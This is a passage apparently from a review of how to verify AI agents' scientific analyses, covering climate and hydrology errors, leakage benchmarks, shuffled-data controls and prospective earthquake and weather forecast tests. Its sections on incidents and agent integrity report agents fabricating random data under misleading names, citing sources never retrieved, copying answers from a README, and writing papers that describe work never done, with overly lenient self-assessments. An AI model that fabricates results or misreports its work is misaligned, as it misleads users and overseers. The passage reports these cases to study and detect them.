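Agents also make ordinary mistakes in data handling and method, and the results often still look plausible. Researchers can find many of these errors without new observations by giving the agent data with a known answer, testing its output against physical laws, or having someone else repeat the analysis. Each check misses some kinds of error.

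### A missing weight in a river-basin analysis

Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, asked language models to calculate the water balance of six large river basins from a climate model's output. In one run, GPT-5 wrote a script that produced a polished figure, with basin averages within 1–2% of the correct values. The script weighted each grid cell by its full area when it should have used only the land area, because part of a coastal cell is ocean, where the land variables are close to zero.

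Suppose a basin has 50 equal cells, of which 48 are all land and two are half ocean, and 2 mm of water a day runs off the land. If the script counts the ocean halves as land without runoff, the average runoff is (48 × 2 + 2 × 1)/50, or 1.96 mm a day, which is 2% too low. Nobody would notice the error in a figure without knowing the correct value.

The study compared two setups for six language models. In one, the models wrote their own Python code. In the other, they could only select and connect tools from a library of 24 that specialists had already checked. These tools handled units, averaging and weighting. Each model attempted seven hydrology tasks four times in each setup, for 168 runs per setup. A run counted as correct only if its numbers matched a reference analysis exactly. When a run crashed, the model received the error message and could try again up to three times.

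| Outcome | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repairs | Checked tools, first attempt | Checked tools, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Plausible but wrong | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Visibly wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crashed | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

The tools raised first-attempt success from 5% to 82%. When the models wrote their own code, most failures were crashes, which do little harm because the user notices them. If the user discarded the crashes and the visibly wrong results, 36 results would remain, and 27 of them (75%) would be wrong. After the models repaired their code, 81 results would remain, and 66 of them (81%) would be wrong. The repairs turned 39 crashes into plausible wrong answers and only six into correct ones, because an error message shows why a script stopped but not whether its method is sound.

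With the checked tools, only about 5% of the plausible results were wrong. All eight wrong results came from one small model, o4-mini, which, for example, took "1985–1989" to mean two years instead of five. Tools can't prevent this kind of error, because the analysis runs correctly on the wrong request.

The 5% success rate is probably a poor guide to current agents. The study used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and it required them to write each script without first looking at the data. The exact-match rule also favours the tools, because it counts a defensible method as wrong if it differs from the reference. But the tools help strong models too. The three strongest models succeeded in 83 of 84 first attempts with the tools, yet they produced 26 of the 39 plausible wrong answers that came from models repairing their own code.

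### Twenty-eight incidents in climate-data systems

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, discuss the river-basin case and add 28 incidents from four systems that their own group built between 2023 and 2026. The systems analyse climate-model output, answer questions about local climate, assess climate risks, and search an archive of environmental data. The group compiled the incidents from session logs, working notes and code histories.

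The system made some errors while looking for data. A request for an Antarctic ice core returned one from Greenland. A request for underwater sound recordings from the Pacific returned 28 datasets, 26 of them from the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica. In another session, the data extraction failed and returned an empty table, but the system still wrote a fluent answer.

Other errors were in the method. One system estimated future climate change by subtracting a reanalysis of the past from a climate model's projection of the future. If the climate model is always 1.5°C too warm and projects 2°C of warming, this method gives 3.5°C. The standard method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past, so the 1.5°C cancels out. Both datasets were correct, so no check of the files would have caught the mistake.

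Agents also made things up. When downloads failed, some generated random numbers and stored them in variables named as if they held climate-model output. In one literature review, the agent cited 21 article identifiers, seven of which had never appeared in its search results.

Some of the longest-lasting errors were ordinary bugs in the software around the language model. One lookup used negative longitudes on a grid numbered from 0 to 360, so for about 14 months places in the Western Hemisphere received temperatures from near the prime meridian. The same system's lookup for local species swapped latitude and longitude for more than two years. The language model made this second bug harder to notice. When the species list for an inland garden included a deep-sea fish, the model wrote that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems".

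Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from the catalogue, because they recorded incidents as they came across them rather than sampling sessions systematically.

### Flawed analyses with higher scores

Kuznetsov and colleagues cite two benchmarks, ScienceAgentBench and DSBench, on which the best agents solved 32.4% and 34.1% of the tasks. Both results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

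A study from October 2026 examined agents' solutions to 220 data-science tasks. According to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of the study, most solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or faulty validation, even when they came from stronger models or more elaborate agent software. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy scores, so picking the highest-scoring solution makes picking a leaky one more likely.

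*LeakBench* (2026) also found, in medicine, that the agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed its leakage audit. Given records of 430,731 hospital admissions, agents chose predictors such as length of stay, which is unknown until the patient leaves.

Stronger models avoid some of these errors. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable built predictive models from disguised market data. Each target covered 20 days, so neighbouring periods overlapped, much like neighbouring months in a climate record. In 28 runs the agent validated its model on randomly chosen periods, and in 26 of those it claimed a score more than 0.2 higher than it later achieved. Under most of the prompts, Sonnet used a random split in 18 of its 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. Several Opus and Fable agents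 noticed that the overlap would leak information into the validation data and kept neighbouring periods together.

Explicitly instructing the agents to group the periods and leave a gap between training and validation data worked even better than using a stronger model. With this instruction in the prompt, no claim exceeded the score by more than 0.049. The instruction is easy to add, but this approach only works for errors that the person writing the prompt already knows about.

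An agent can also get the right numbers without doing the analysis. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, describes a run in which the agent copied the expected answers from a README file and never read the training data. Agreement with published numbers is therefore weak evidence of a sound analysis if the agent could have found those numbers.

### Agents reviewing their own work and each other's

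Most agents check their work before they finish, but often superficially. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that they tend to check whether the code runs and the output files exist, not whether the result fits the evidence. The script without land-fraction weighting would pass such a review.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well current agents can carry out a whole study. They collected 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, mostly from scientists at US national laboratories. Nine agents each had to write a paper on every problem. The agents could search the internet and revise their work several times, with no time limit.

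None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) adds that 58 of the agents' 64 self-assessments were too lenient.

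A paper failed the check if it missed a single item, so the 114 failures are not all equally serious. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, which may have helped its own. But the agents were given all the conditions in advance, including the rule that every number must trace back to a log, so hidden requirements did not cause the failures.

A second agent may not be an independent check, because agents can influence one another. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent made a group less accurate and more unanimous. Agents that review a result should therefore each reach a conclusion before seeing anyone else's.

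### Shuffled data and repeated runs

A negative control is an analysis of data from which someone has removed the signal, so the right answer is "nothing". Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, combine negative controls with repeated runs. Their method works for any yes-or-no question about a dataset:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately. Every column keeps its values, but any relationship between columns disappears.
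2. Make several versions of both the real and the shuffled data, with changes that should not affect a competent analyst. Rewolinski and colleagues added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the names around, or began the question with a claim that the answer was yes or that it was no.
3. Run the agent 20 times with each of these five changes, which gives 100 answers for the real data and 100 for the shuffled data. Each answer is a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
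4. Test whether the average answer for the real data is reliably above 50.
5. Measure how much the two sets of answers overlap.

The overlap is

overlap = ∫ min[f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)] dx

where the two f's are smooth curves fitted to the answers, each with an area of 1. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues require it to be below 0.2.

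Suppose 70% of an agent's answers with the real data are above 60 and 30% are between 40 and 60. With the shuffled data, 10% are above 60, 20% are between 40 and 60, and 70% are below 40. Adding the smaller share in each range gives an overlap of roughly 0.3 (0.1 + 0.2 + 0). This agent would fail because it gives too many of the same answers with the shuffled data, where there is nothing to find.

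Rewolinski and colleagues applied the method to 11 public datasets with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Five datasets passed both tests. Another five failed both because the agent's average answer was no. One of the failing datasets came from a disputed 2014 paper claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people than those with male names. The agent's answers to that question overlapped by 0.55 with its answers for shuffled data.

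The remaining dataset concerned class sizes and test results in Californian schools. Its average answer of 55.8 passed the first test, but it failed the second because its overlap was 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both tests because its overlap was only 0.10. So six of the 11 datasets did not support a positive conclusion. The agent usually answered no for five of those six, so it was not necessarily wrong about them. But a user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes for any of the 11.

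The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data. In some of these runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't solve the problem. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequencies for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data.

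For most of the datasets, five runs were enough to settle the classification, but the three closest cases needed far more.

### Errors that shuffling misses

Running an agent 100 times on one dataset measures how consistent the agent is but adds no evidence about the world. For the Californian schools, the answers had a standard deviation of 19.9, so the average of 100 runs had a standard error of 2.0, and the average of 55.8 was 2.9 standard errors above 50. With 10,000 runs the standard error would be 0.2, so an average of 50.5 would pass the first test.

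A chance pattern in the real data can also pass both tests. Suppose two unrelated variables happen to correlate so strongly that chance would produce such a correlation in only one dataset out of 20. The agent may report this correlation in every run on the real data, but in only about five of the 100 runs on shuffled data. The overlap is then about 0.05, so the false result passes.

Shuffling destroys autocorrelation, which is its most serious weakness as a negative control in environmental science. In the earlier example of two unrelated but persistent series of 480 months, an agent that treats the months as independent will find a "significant" correlation about half the time. After shuffling, the months are independent, so the same faulty test gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and the agent's method looks sound.

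A better control for time series preserves each series' autocorrelation and seasonal cycle but pairs values from different years. The researcher shifts one series relative to the other by a whole number of years and moves the values that fall off the end to the beginning. Forty years of data allow only 39 such shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 40, and neighbouring shifts may give similar results. Rewolinski and colleagues list controls that preserve more of the data's structure as future work.

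Shuffling can also produce absurd data, such as heavy snow in August. An agent that recognises the data as nonsense will answer no, and the two sets of answers will then differ for a reason unrelated to its skill as an analyst.

Shuffling reveals leakage only when the agent's own procedure causes it. Choosing 100 of 5,000 pure-noise predictors before cross-validation gives an error rate of 3%, so a negative control immediately reveals this mistake. Shuffling can't reveal leakage from a predictor that would be unknown when the prediction is made, such as the number of firefighters eventually sent to a wildfire. That number predicts the fire's size in the real data but not after shuffling, exactly as a genuine signal would. Shuffling also misses duplicate records, because shuffling the columns separately breaks up the copies.

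### Planted signals

Negative controls show how often an agent finds something that isn't there. To find out how often it misses something real, researchers can plant an effect of known size. Rewolinski and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each dataset, used its predictions as the signal, and added random noise with

noise variance = signal variance × (1 − s)/s

where s is the share of the total variance that the signal explains. For a signal that explains 10%, the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, and for 1% it is 99 times. As the signal became stronger, the agent's answers became more positive in most datasets and overlapped less with its answers for shuffled data. In two datasets the answers became less positive. This was correct, because the question asked about an effect in one direction and the signal ran in the other.

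The comparison can also use data with a weak planted signal instead of shuffled data, which tests whether an effect is large enough to matter. When Rewolinski and colleagues planted a signal that explained 1% of the variance, two of the five datasets that had passed the shuffled-data comparison failed. For those two, the agent answered yes on the planted signal as well as on the real data, so its yes on the real data did not show that the effect explained more than 1% of the variance.

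Planted signals are especially useful for interpreting a negative result. In the example with 480 months of data and about 50 effective observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. A relationship of that strength explains about 8% of the variance, and a careful agent would detect it only about half the time. The agent's report of "no relationship" is therefore almost no evidence against an effect that explains 1%. A researcher can plant effects of several sizes to find the smallest one that the agent reliably detects.

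Researchers can also test how an agent processes data by adding a known signal to the raw files. In the basin with 50 cells, they could add 1 mm of runoff a day over all the land. A correct script would give an increase of 1.00 mm, and the script without land-fraction weighting would give 0.98 mm. The test detects this error only if the researcher investigates differences as small as 2%. It also misses errors that don't affect the added signal. For example, if the extra runoff is the same in every year, an agent that loads 2006 instead of 2019 will still report the correct increase.

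### Simulated worlds

In a simulated world, the researcher knows every value, not just one planted effect. For example, a climate model's run from 1850 to 2100 can stand in for the real Earth. The agent receives the simulated years up to 2020 as its observations and predicts the climate of 2100, and the researcher compares the prediction with the simulated climate for that year. The simulated landscapes in the mapping studies worked the same way, as did the invented task with coloured shapes that Luo and colleagues gave to two AI scientists.

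Simulations can also show whether an agent states its uncertainty correctly, which a single real record rarely can. If the agent analyses 100 separate simulated worlds, about 95 of its 95% intervals should contain the true value. If only 70 do, the intervals are too narrow.

The errors a simulation reveals depend on its design. For example, a simulation could miss the error made by the system that subtracted a reanalysis of the past from a climate model's projection of the future. If the simulated observations come from the same climate model as the projections, there is no bias between them, and the faulty method gives the right answer. The error appears only if the observations come from a different model.

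Tests can miss weighting errors in a similar way. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, a third of the cells lie within 30° of a pole, but they cover only 13% of the Earth's surface. An agent that weights all cells equally will therefore get a global average temperature that is too low. A test using simulated data with the same temperature everywhere can't detect this error, because any weighted average of a constant equals that constant.

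Simulated data also tend to be tidier than real data. The catalogue by Kuznetsov and colleagues includes rainfall files whose stated unit didn't match the numbers, and the group's software contained two earlier, contradictory interpretations of those files. An agent may do well in a hundred clean simulations and still misread files like these. Researchers can make the test harder by adding faults they have seen in real archives, but they can't add faults they don't know about.

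Someone other than the agent should build the simulation. If the agent writes both the simulator and the analysis, it can put the same mistaken assumption into both and still recover the answer set in the simulation. The researcher must also keep the answers out of any file the agent can open.

### Physical-consistency tests

Physical laws provide a check even when nobody knows the right answer. Over any period, the water that falls on a river basin must equal the water that evaporates, runs off or goes into storage. If an agent converts the units of rainfall but not those of runoff, the two sides will not balance.

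But this test would have missed the error in the river-basin study. If the terms balance in every cell, their weighted averages also balance, provided the script uses the same weights for each term. GPT-5's faulty weights could therefore pull average rainfall, evaporation and runoff towards zero together without upsetting the balance.

*When LLMs Solve ODEs* examines similar blind spots in language models' numerical solutions to equations that describe change over time. One check tests whether a quantity that should stay constant, such as energy, does. This can catch solutions that go badly wrong, but it misses errors in timing. Suppose a weight on a frictionless spring swings 1% too fast in the agent's solution. Its energy stays constant, but after 50 swings the weight is half a swing ahead, on the opposite side from where it should be. A solution in which the stretched spring never moves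 also passes.

Another check tests whether each small step obeys the governing equation. The fast spring fails because its acceleration is about 2% too large for its position, and the motionless spring fails because it should be accelerating. Across six leading models, the check's results had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 with the true error. However, the check can miss a solution that starts from the wrong conditions but obeys the equation at every step. It also requires a known equation, which researchers have for a spring and for much of the atmosphere's motion, but rarely for an ecosystem.

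Expectations weaker than physical laws can also help reveal errors. In one of the 28 incidents, a system reported 0.30 droughts a year under both a high-emission and a low-emission scenario, and slightly more drying under the low one. Reviewers concluded that the figures were mostly noise, since they came from only three climate models with one run each. But such expectations can introduce bias, because researchers who recheck only surprising results will miss errors that confirm what they expect.

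### Independent reanalysis

In an independent reanalysis, another person or agent answers the same question from the same data without seeing the original code or results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this for 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents received only the original data and a description of the methods, and they recovered most of the published results. Their success varied considerably between language models and between papers. The system also traced each discrepancy to its source, which matters because a mismatch alone doesn't show which analysis is wrong.

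Repeating an analysis catches errors best when they vary from one attempt to the next. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found that agents reusing neuroscience data made subtle mistakes that looked reasonable, but the same agent often made different ones when it repeated a task. Comparing several attempts would therefore have exposed many of them.

In the river-basin study, different models often made the same errors. One task asked for statistics on daily river flow, and five of the six models averaged the flow over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the floods. If each model had an independent 20% chance of making this mistake, the chance of at least five making it would be only 0.16%. The models probably shared a tendency to make this mistake, and a vote among them would have confirmed the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise against relying on agreement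 between language models.

Having people analyse the same data may provide a more varied check, because repeated runs of one agent can understate how much competent analysts would disagree. Twenty-nine teams of human analysts had also used one of the 11 datasets in the shuffling study to judge whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the teams' reports on the same scale of 0 to 100. About 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs concluded yes. The agent's answers clustered around 70 and 40, while the human ones were spread more evenly.

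A second analyst who works from a written description of the methods can reveal a bug in the code, but will repeat a mistake in the methods, such as subtracting reanalysis data from a climate model's future projection. An analyst who starts from the question and the raw data is more likely to notice that mistake. Neither can correct for a coincidence in the data. If rainfall followed an ocean pattern by chance for 34 years, every careful analyst of those years will find the same relationship.

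## Prospective tests and newly collected data

Only new data can show whether a rainfall pattern found in 34 years of records was a coincidence. The most trustworthy new data come from events that happen after a modeller has finalised the forecasts. Weather forecasters can collect enough such data in a few months, but earthquake forecasters may need ten years or more. Field surveys, withheld regions and old records can provide data sooner, although these data are seldom fully independent of the model.

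### Three kinds of test

In their review of earthquake forecasting, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. In a retrospective test, the modeller compares forecasts with past events that they may already know about. In a pseudo-prospective test, the modeller fits the model to data up to a certain date and then forecasts a later period that is already over. Igilik's blind test in Central Asia was pseudo-prospective. In a prospective test, the modeller issues the forecasts before the events happen. The table shows which errors each test prevents when carried out properly.

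| How a modeller could be misled | Retrospective | Pseudo-prospective | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model's numbers to the test events | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| Choosing the design, or the best of many models, after learning what happened | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| Using a language model that has read about the events | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| Using later corrections to the input data | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
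| Choosing the score, or when to stop the test, after seeing results | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last error can still occur in a prospective test unless the modeller also fixes the scoring rules in advance. A modeller could also issue 100 different forecasts and publicise only the one that came true, so someone else needs to keep a record of them all.

### How the earthquake collaboratory works

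The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international group of seismologists that has run prospective experiments since 2007. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts*, describe the procedure:

1. The participants agree in advance on the region, the smallest earthquake that counts, the official catalogue and the format of the forecasts.
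2. Each forecast states the expected number of earthquakes in every cell of a grid, for every range of magnitudes.
3. Modellers with five-year forecasts submit them before the period begins. Those with daily forecasts submit a program, which a testing centre installs and runs automatically.
4. The testing centre compares all the forecasts with the official catalogue, using the same tests for each.

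Three of the tests check whether a forecast is consistent with the number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes that occurred. Another measure compares a model B with a baseline A:

information gain per earthquake = (N_A − N_B)/N + (1/N) Σ ln(λ_B/λ_A)

Here N_A and N_B are the total numbers of earthquakes that A and B forecast, and N is the number that occurred. The sum runs over the earthquakes that occurred, and λ_A and λ_B are the rates that A and B gave for the cell and magnitude range of each one. If both models forecast the same total and B's rate is twice A's wherever an earthquake occurs, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. If B instead forecasts twice A's rate everywhere, its higher total reduces the gain. For example, if ten earthquakes occur and A forecasts ten, B forecasts 20, and the gain is (10 − 20)/10 + 0.69, or −0.31.

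CSEP applies its rules strictly. One daily model for Italy forecast 342 times as many earthquakes as occurred because of a bug in its code. The modellers fixed the bug during the experiment, but the rules excluded the corrected version from the test. Allowing such corrections would also let modellers tune their programs to results they had already seen.

CSEP's simulation-based tests also exclude models that generate simulated earthquakes too slowly, including three of the five neural models that Stockman and colleagues compared with ETAS.

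### Results from California and Italy

In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report on 27 models that produced 51,625 next-day forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018. The main analysis covers the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, of which 597 occurred. Many were versions of the aftershock models ETAS and STEP. Twenty of the 21 were consistent with the number of earthquakes, 15 with their locations and 20 with their magnitudes.

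The result for the number of earthquakes depends heavily on the choice of test. Only two models passed with a Poisson distribution. Twenty passed with a negative binomial distribution, which suits clustered earthquakes better but gives wide intervals that are easy to fall within. One model passed despite forecasting about 44% too many earthquakes. The preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, reported that about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, rather than 95%. The forecasts had not changed, so the difference probably comes from the scoring. Taroni and colleagues defend adding new tests after an experiment has begun, because the forecasts are still independent of the data. That is reasonable if researchers also report the old tests' results, as the published California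 paper does.

The models issued their forecasts at midnight, and all the forecasts were too low on the days when the largest sequences began. After the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010, they stayed too low for about two days. But from January 2009 to September 2010 as a whole, the two best models had an information gain of about 5.85 per active cell (a cell with at least one earthquake) over a baseline whose rates never change. This is equivalent to giving those cells about 350 times as much probability without changing the total forecast. In a period with only 15 active cells, the best gain was 0.81, which was not statistically significant.

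Even an experiment of this size contained few large earthquakes. In the preprint's supplement, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compare models on earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more over two periods, which had only seven and six of them. They also report that system failures permanently destroyed some forecasts, and that STEP, one of the best early models, dropped out because of a software licence, so a decade-long prospective test also depends on someone maintaining the programs throughout.

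An earlier Californian experiment shows how a retrospective advantage can disappear. In 2014, Rhoades and colleagues made 16 hybrids by combining a leading forecast, based on the locations of past small earthquakes, with other forecasts. They fitted the hybrids to at most 31 earthquakes from 2006–2010. On those same earthquakes, five hybrids were significantly better than the original forecast, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested all 16 on the 40 earthquakes from 2011–2020 and found that none was significantly better than the original forecast.

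The hybrids for southern California forecast 44 earthquakes for that decade, but only 13 and 16 occurred in the two areas they covered. They had been fitted to an unusually active period that included the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence. The test included too few earthquakes to rule out a small advantage for the hybrids. But the best hybrid had gained more than 0.5 per earthquake in the retrospective test, and no gain near that size appeared in the new data.

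In Italy, Taroni and colleagues tested four daily earthquake forecasting models over five years, against 97 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. A version of ETAS forecast 14% too many earthquakes but passed all three consistency tests. It ranked first within a few months and stayed there. The two STEP models failed on location because they forecast aftershocks in too small an area.

The five-year forecasts were harder to judge because only 14 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred, and ten of them belonged to the 2012 Emilia sequence. Models that relied on regional differences in b, which describes the proportion of small to large earthquakes, generally did badly. They had also done badly in the test on past earthquakes described in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010). Retrospective tests are therefore useful for rejecting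 models, because a bad score is a serious warning when hindsight can produce a good one.

*Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten years. They found stable rankings and concluded that ten years can be enough in Italy to separate better models from worse ones. Some of this stability is automatic, because the ten-year results include the first five years.

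### Replaying past decades

Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, avoided a long wait by replaying the years 2000–2023 in the Sichuan–Yunnan region. They compared two versions of ETAS, one with the same background rate everywhere and one whose background rate varies from place to place. For each of the 288 months, they took the following steps:

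1. Fit both versions to earthquakes from 1985 up to the day before the month began, using records from 1970–1984 as additional history.
2. Simulate the month 100,000 times with each version.
3. Count the simulated earthquakes in each cell, for six cell sizes and five magnitude thresholds.
4. Score each version by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the number of earthquakes that occurred.

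The version with a varying background did better when the test included earthquakes down to magnitude 3.0 or 3.5, and when the researchers treated the whole region as a single cell. With small cells and higher magnitudes, there were so few earthquakes that the results were mostly due to chance.

In some cells, more earthquakes occurred than in any of the 100,000 simulations. Counting simulations would give such an outcome a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Li and colleagues tried three solutions: extending the curve of simulated counts, assigning a fixed probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and leaving the case out. The fixed probability lowers a model's score by 23 points for a single cell, since ln 10⁻¹⁰ is −23. The ranking was sensitive to this choice, so a researcher who made it after seeing the scores could influence which model ranked first. Li and colleagues reported all three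 and preferred extending the curve, partly on theoretical grounds.

Refitting every month kept later earthquakes out of the fitted numbers. But the researchers designed the experiment knowing about the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake, which struck the region in 2008. This probably had little effect on the comparison, because the two versions differ only in the background rate. The platform behind the experiment has issued earthquake forecasts for the region since June 2024, which will allow a prospective test.

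A replay can be less fair when it compares new models with old forecasts. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) made the Californian forecasts available to other researchers. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026), a newer model that combines ETAS with information about faults beat the older models in most periods. The newer model's developers could have known about some of the test earthquakes, whereas the older forecasts were produced before those earthquakes happened. The newer model may well be better, but a fair comparison requires new earthquakes.

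### How long a test takes

Suppose a model raises alarms that cover 20% of a region at any time, and its developers claim that 40% of large earthquakes will fall inside them. If earthquakes were equally likely everywhere, random alarms would catch 20%. The number of earthquakes needed to tell the two apart is roughly

n = {[1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)}²

where p₀ is the hit rate by chance and p₁ is the claimed hit rate. The number 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 sets a power of 80%. With p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.4, n is about 29. The model then has to catch at least ten of the 29. Random alarms would do this 5% of the time, and a model as good as claimed would do it 79% of the time. If three large earthquakes occur each year, the test takes almost ten years.

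The waiting time depends strongly on the share of earthquakes the model catches. A model that catches 60% needs about ten events, or a little over three years, while one that catches 30% needs about 109, or 36 years.

Real tests can take longer because earthquakes cluster. If two of the three earthquakes each year are aftershocks of the third, the region provides only one independent event a year, so collecting 29 takes 29 years. Clustering can also make a trivial rule look skilful. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) describes a rule that predicts another earthquake within 21 days and 50 km of every earthquake above a certain size. The rule performs far better than chance on some standard tests, although it uses only the tendency of earthquakes to follow one another.

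The baseline of 20% may also be too easy to beat. If half of all past earthquakes occurred in the most active 20% of the region, permanent alarms there would catch about 50% of future ones. A model that caught 40% would look better than chance but be worse than a map of past earthquakes.

Testing many models lengthens the wait for data. If an agent submits 20 models, lowering each model's allowed chance of a false pass from 5% to 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5%. But it also raises the number of earthquakes needed from 29 to about 59, and that many would take 20 years to occur.

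Seismologists can shorten the test by counting smaller earthquakes. The Californian experiment had about 54 earthquakes a year above magnitude 3.95. This works only if a model that forecasts small earthquakes well also forecasts large ones well, which seismologists can't check using the small earthquakes alone.

### Weather forecasts tested in real time

Tests of weather models produce evidence much faster. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a test of Google's AI model on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026, after the model's training data ended on 30 June. For conditions above the surface, its forecasts were on average about 10% better than those of the European Centre's AI ensemble over the first week of each forecast. The lead was larger near the surface, but part of it came from the choice of reference data, which had a finer grid than the European forecasts. When checked against weather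 station measurements, the model's wind-speed forecasts were 5% better than the baselines. Six weeks is long enough to detect differences of this size, but the test covered only one season and can't show how the model handles winter storms.

Forecasts for several weeks ahead are harder. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI models built for daily weather often do worse than climatology after about ten days. In 2025 the European Centre began a competition called AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit global forecasts every week for the third and fourth weeks ahead. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, describe their entry, MicroDuet, which learns to correct systematic errors in other models' forecasts. In the first season, from September to November 2025, MicroDuet ranked first for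 temperature, pressure and rainfall at both lead times. Its competitors included 34 teams and the physics-based models of six forecasting centres.

MicroDuet's skill was modest. For rainfall, it was 0.06–0.07 over climatology, while all six centres' models scored below 0. This result agrees with the retrospective tests, in which the same correction method gave the European Centre's rainfall forecasts a skill of about 0.07 for 2016–2024. The hybrid earthquake models showed no such agreement. One season has only about 13 weekly forecasts, and weather patterns can persist from one week to the next, so a single season's win could be luck. MicroDuet also came first in the following season, which makes luck less likely. Its early forecast of a cold spell in the eastern United States in December 2025 is weaker evidence, because it is a single success selected after the event.

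New test data for hurricane forecasts accumulate more slowly than for daily weather but faster than for earthquakes. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model had the lowest overall error in forecasting the tracks of Atlantic hurricanes in 2025. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model was again the most accurate in the 2026 season up to 6 September, both in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. The second season adds important evidence because an Atlantic season has only about a dozen storms, and the many forecasts for each storm tend to share the same errors.

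### New samples, withheld regions and other instruments

Researchers can also test a finished model by collecting new data. An ecologist who has mapped soil animals, for example, can leave the map unchanged, draw new sites at random and visit them in a single summer. With 100 sites and roughly normal errors, the 95% interval for the map's typical error extends about 14% above and below the estimate. This probability sample avoids the uneven coverage of older samples, but the new data may still be linked to the training data in other ways. If the same laboratory counts the animals in both surveys, a counting mistake will affect both datasets. A dry summer may also reduce the counts everywhere, making the map look wrong for a reason unrelated to its predictions. The ecologist has to reach the sites drawn, because replacing a remote site with one beside a road brings back the bias that random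 selection was meant to remove.

Withholding a whole region requires no new fieldwork. A team could build a flood model without any data from one country, then test it there. Neighbouring countries share the same storms, so the team should also withhold their data for the test dates. Even if the withheld country has hundreds of gauges, the test shows only how well the model transfers to one new country. The test also loses its value if the developers choose a country that they expect to be easy, or if their language model has been exposed to accounts of its floods.

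Testing a model against data from a different instrument can expose errors that the training instrument would repeat. Google's carbon dioxide study used ground stations for this reason. But scientists often calibrate satellites against ground stations, and AI weather models train on analyses that include data from many weather stations. Before calling two instruments independent, researchers need to check whether one has already helped to correct the other.

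### Old records and geological archives

Some past events can be almost as useful as future ones for testing a model. Suppose an archive holds a paper ledger of river levels from 1900 to 1950. If a team finalises its model before anyone digitises the ledger, neither the researchers nor their language model can have fitted the model to those figures, and the team gets 50 years of test data without waiting for new measurements.

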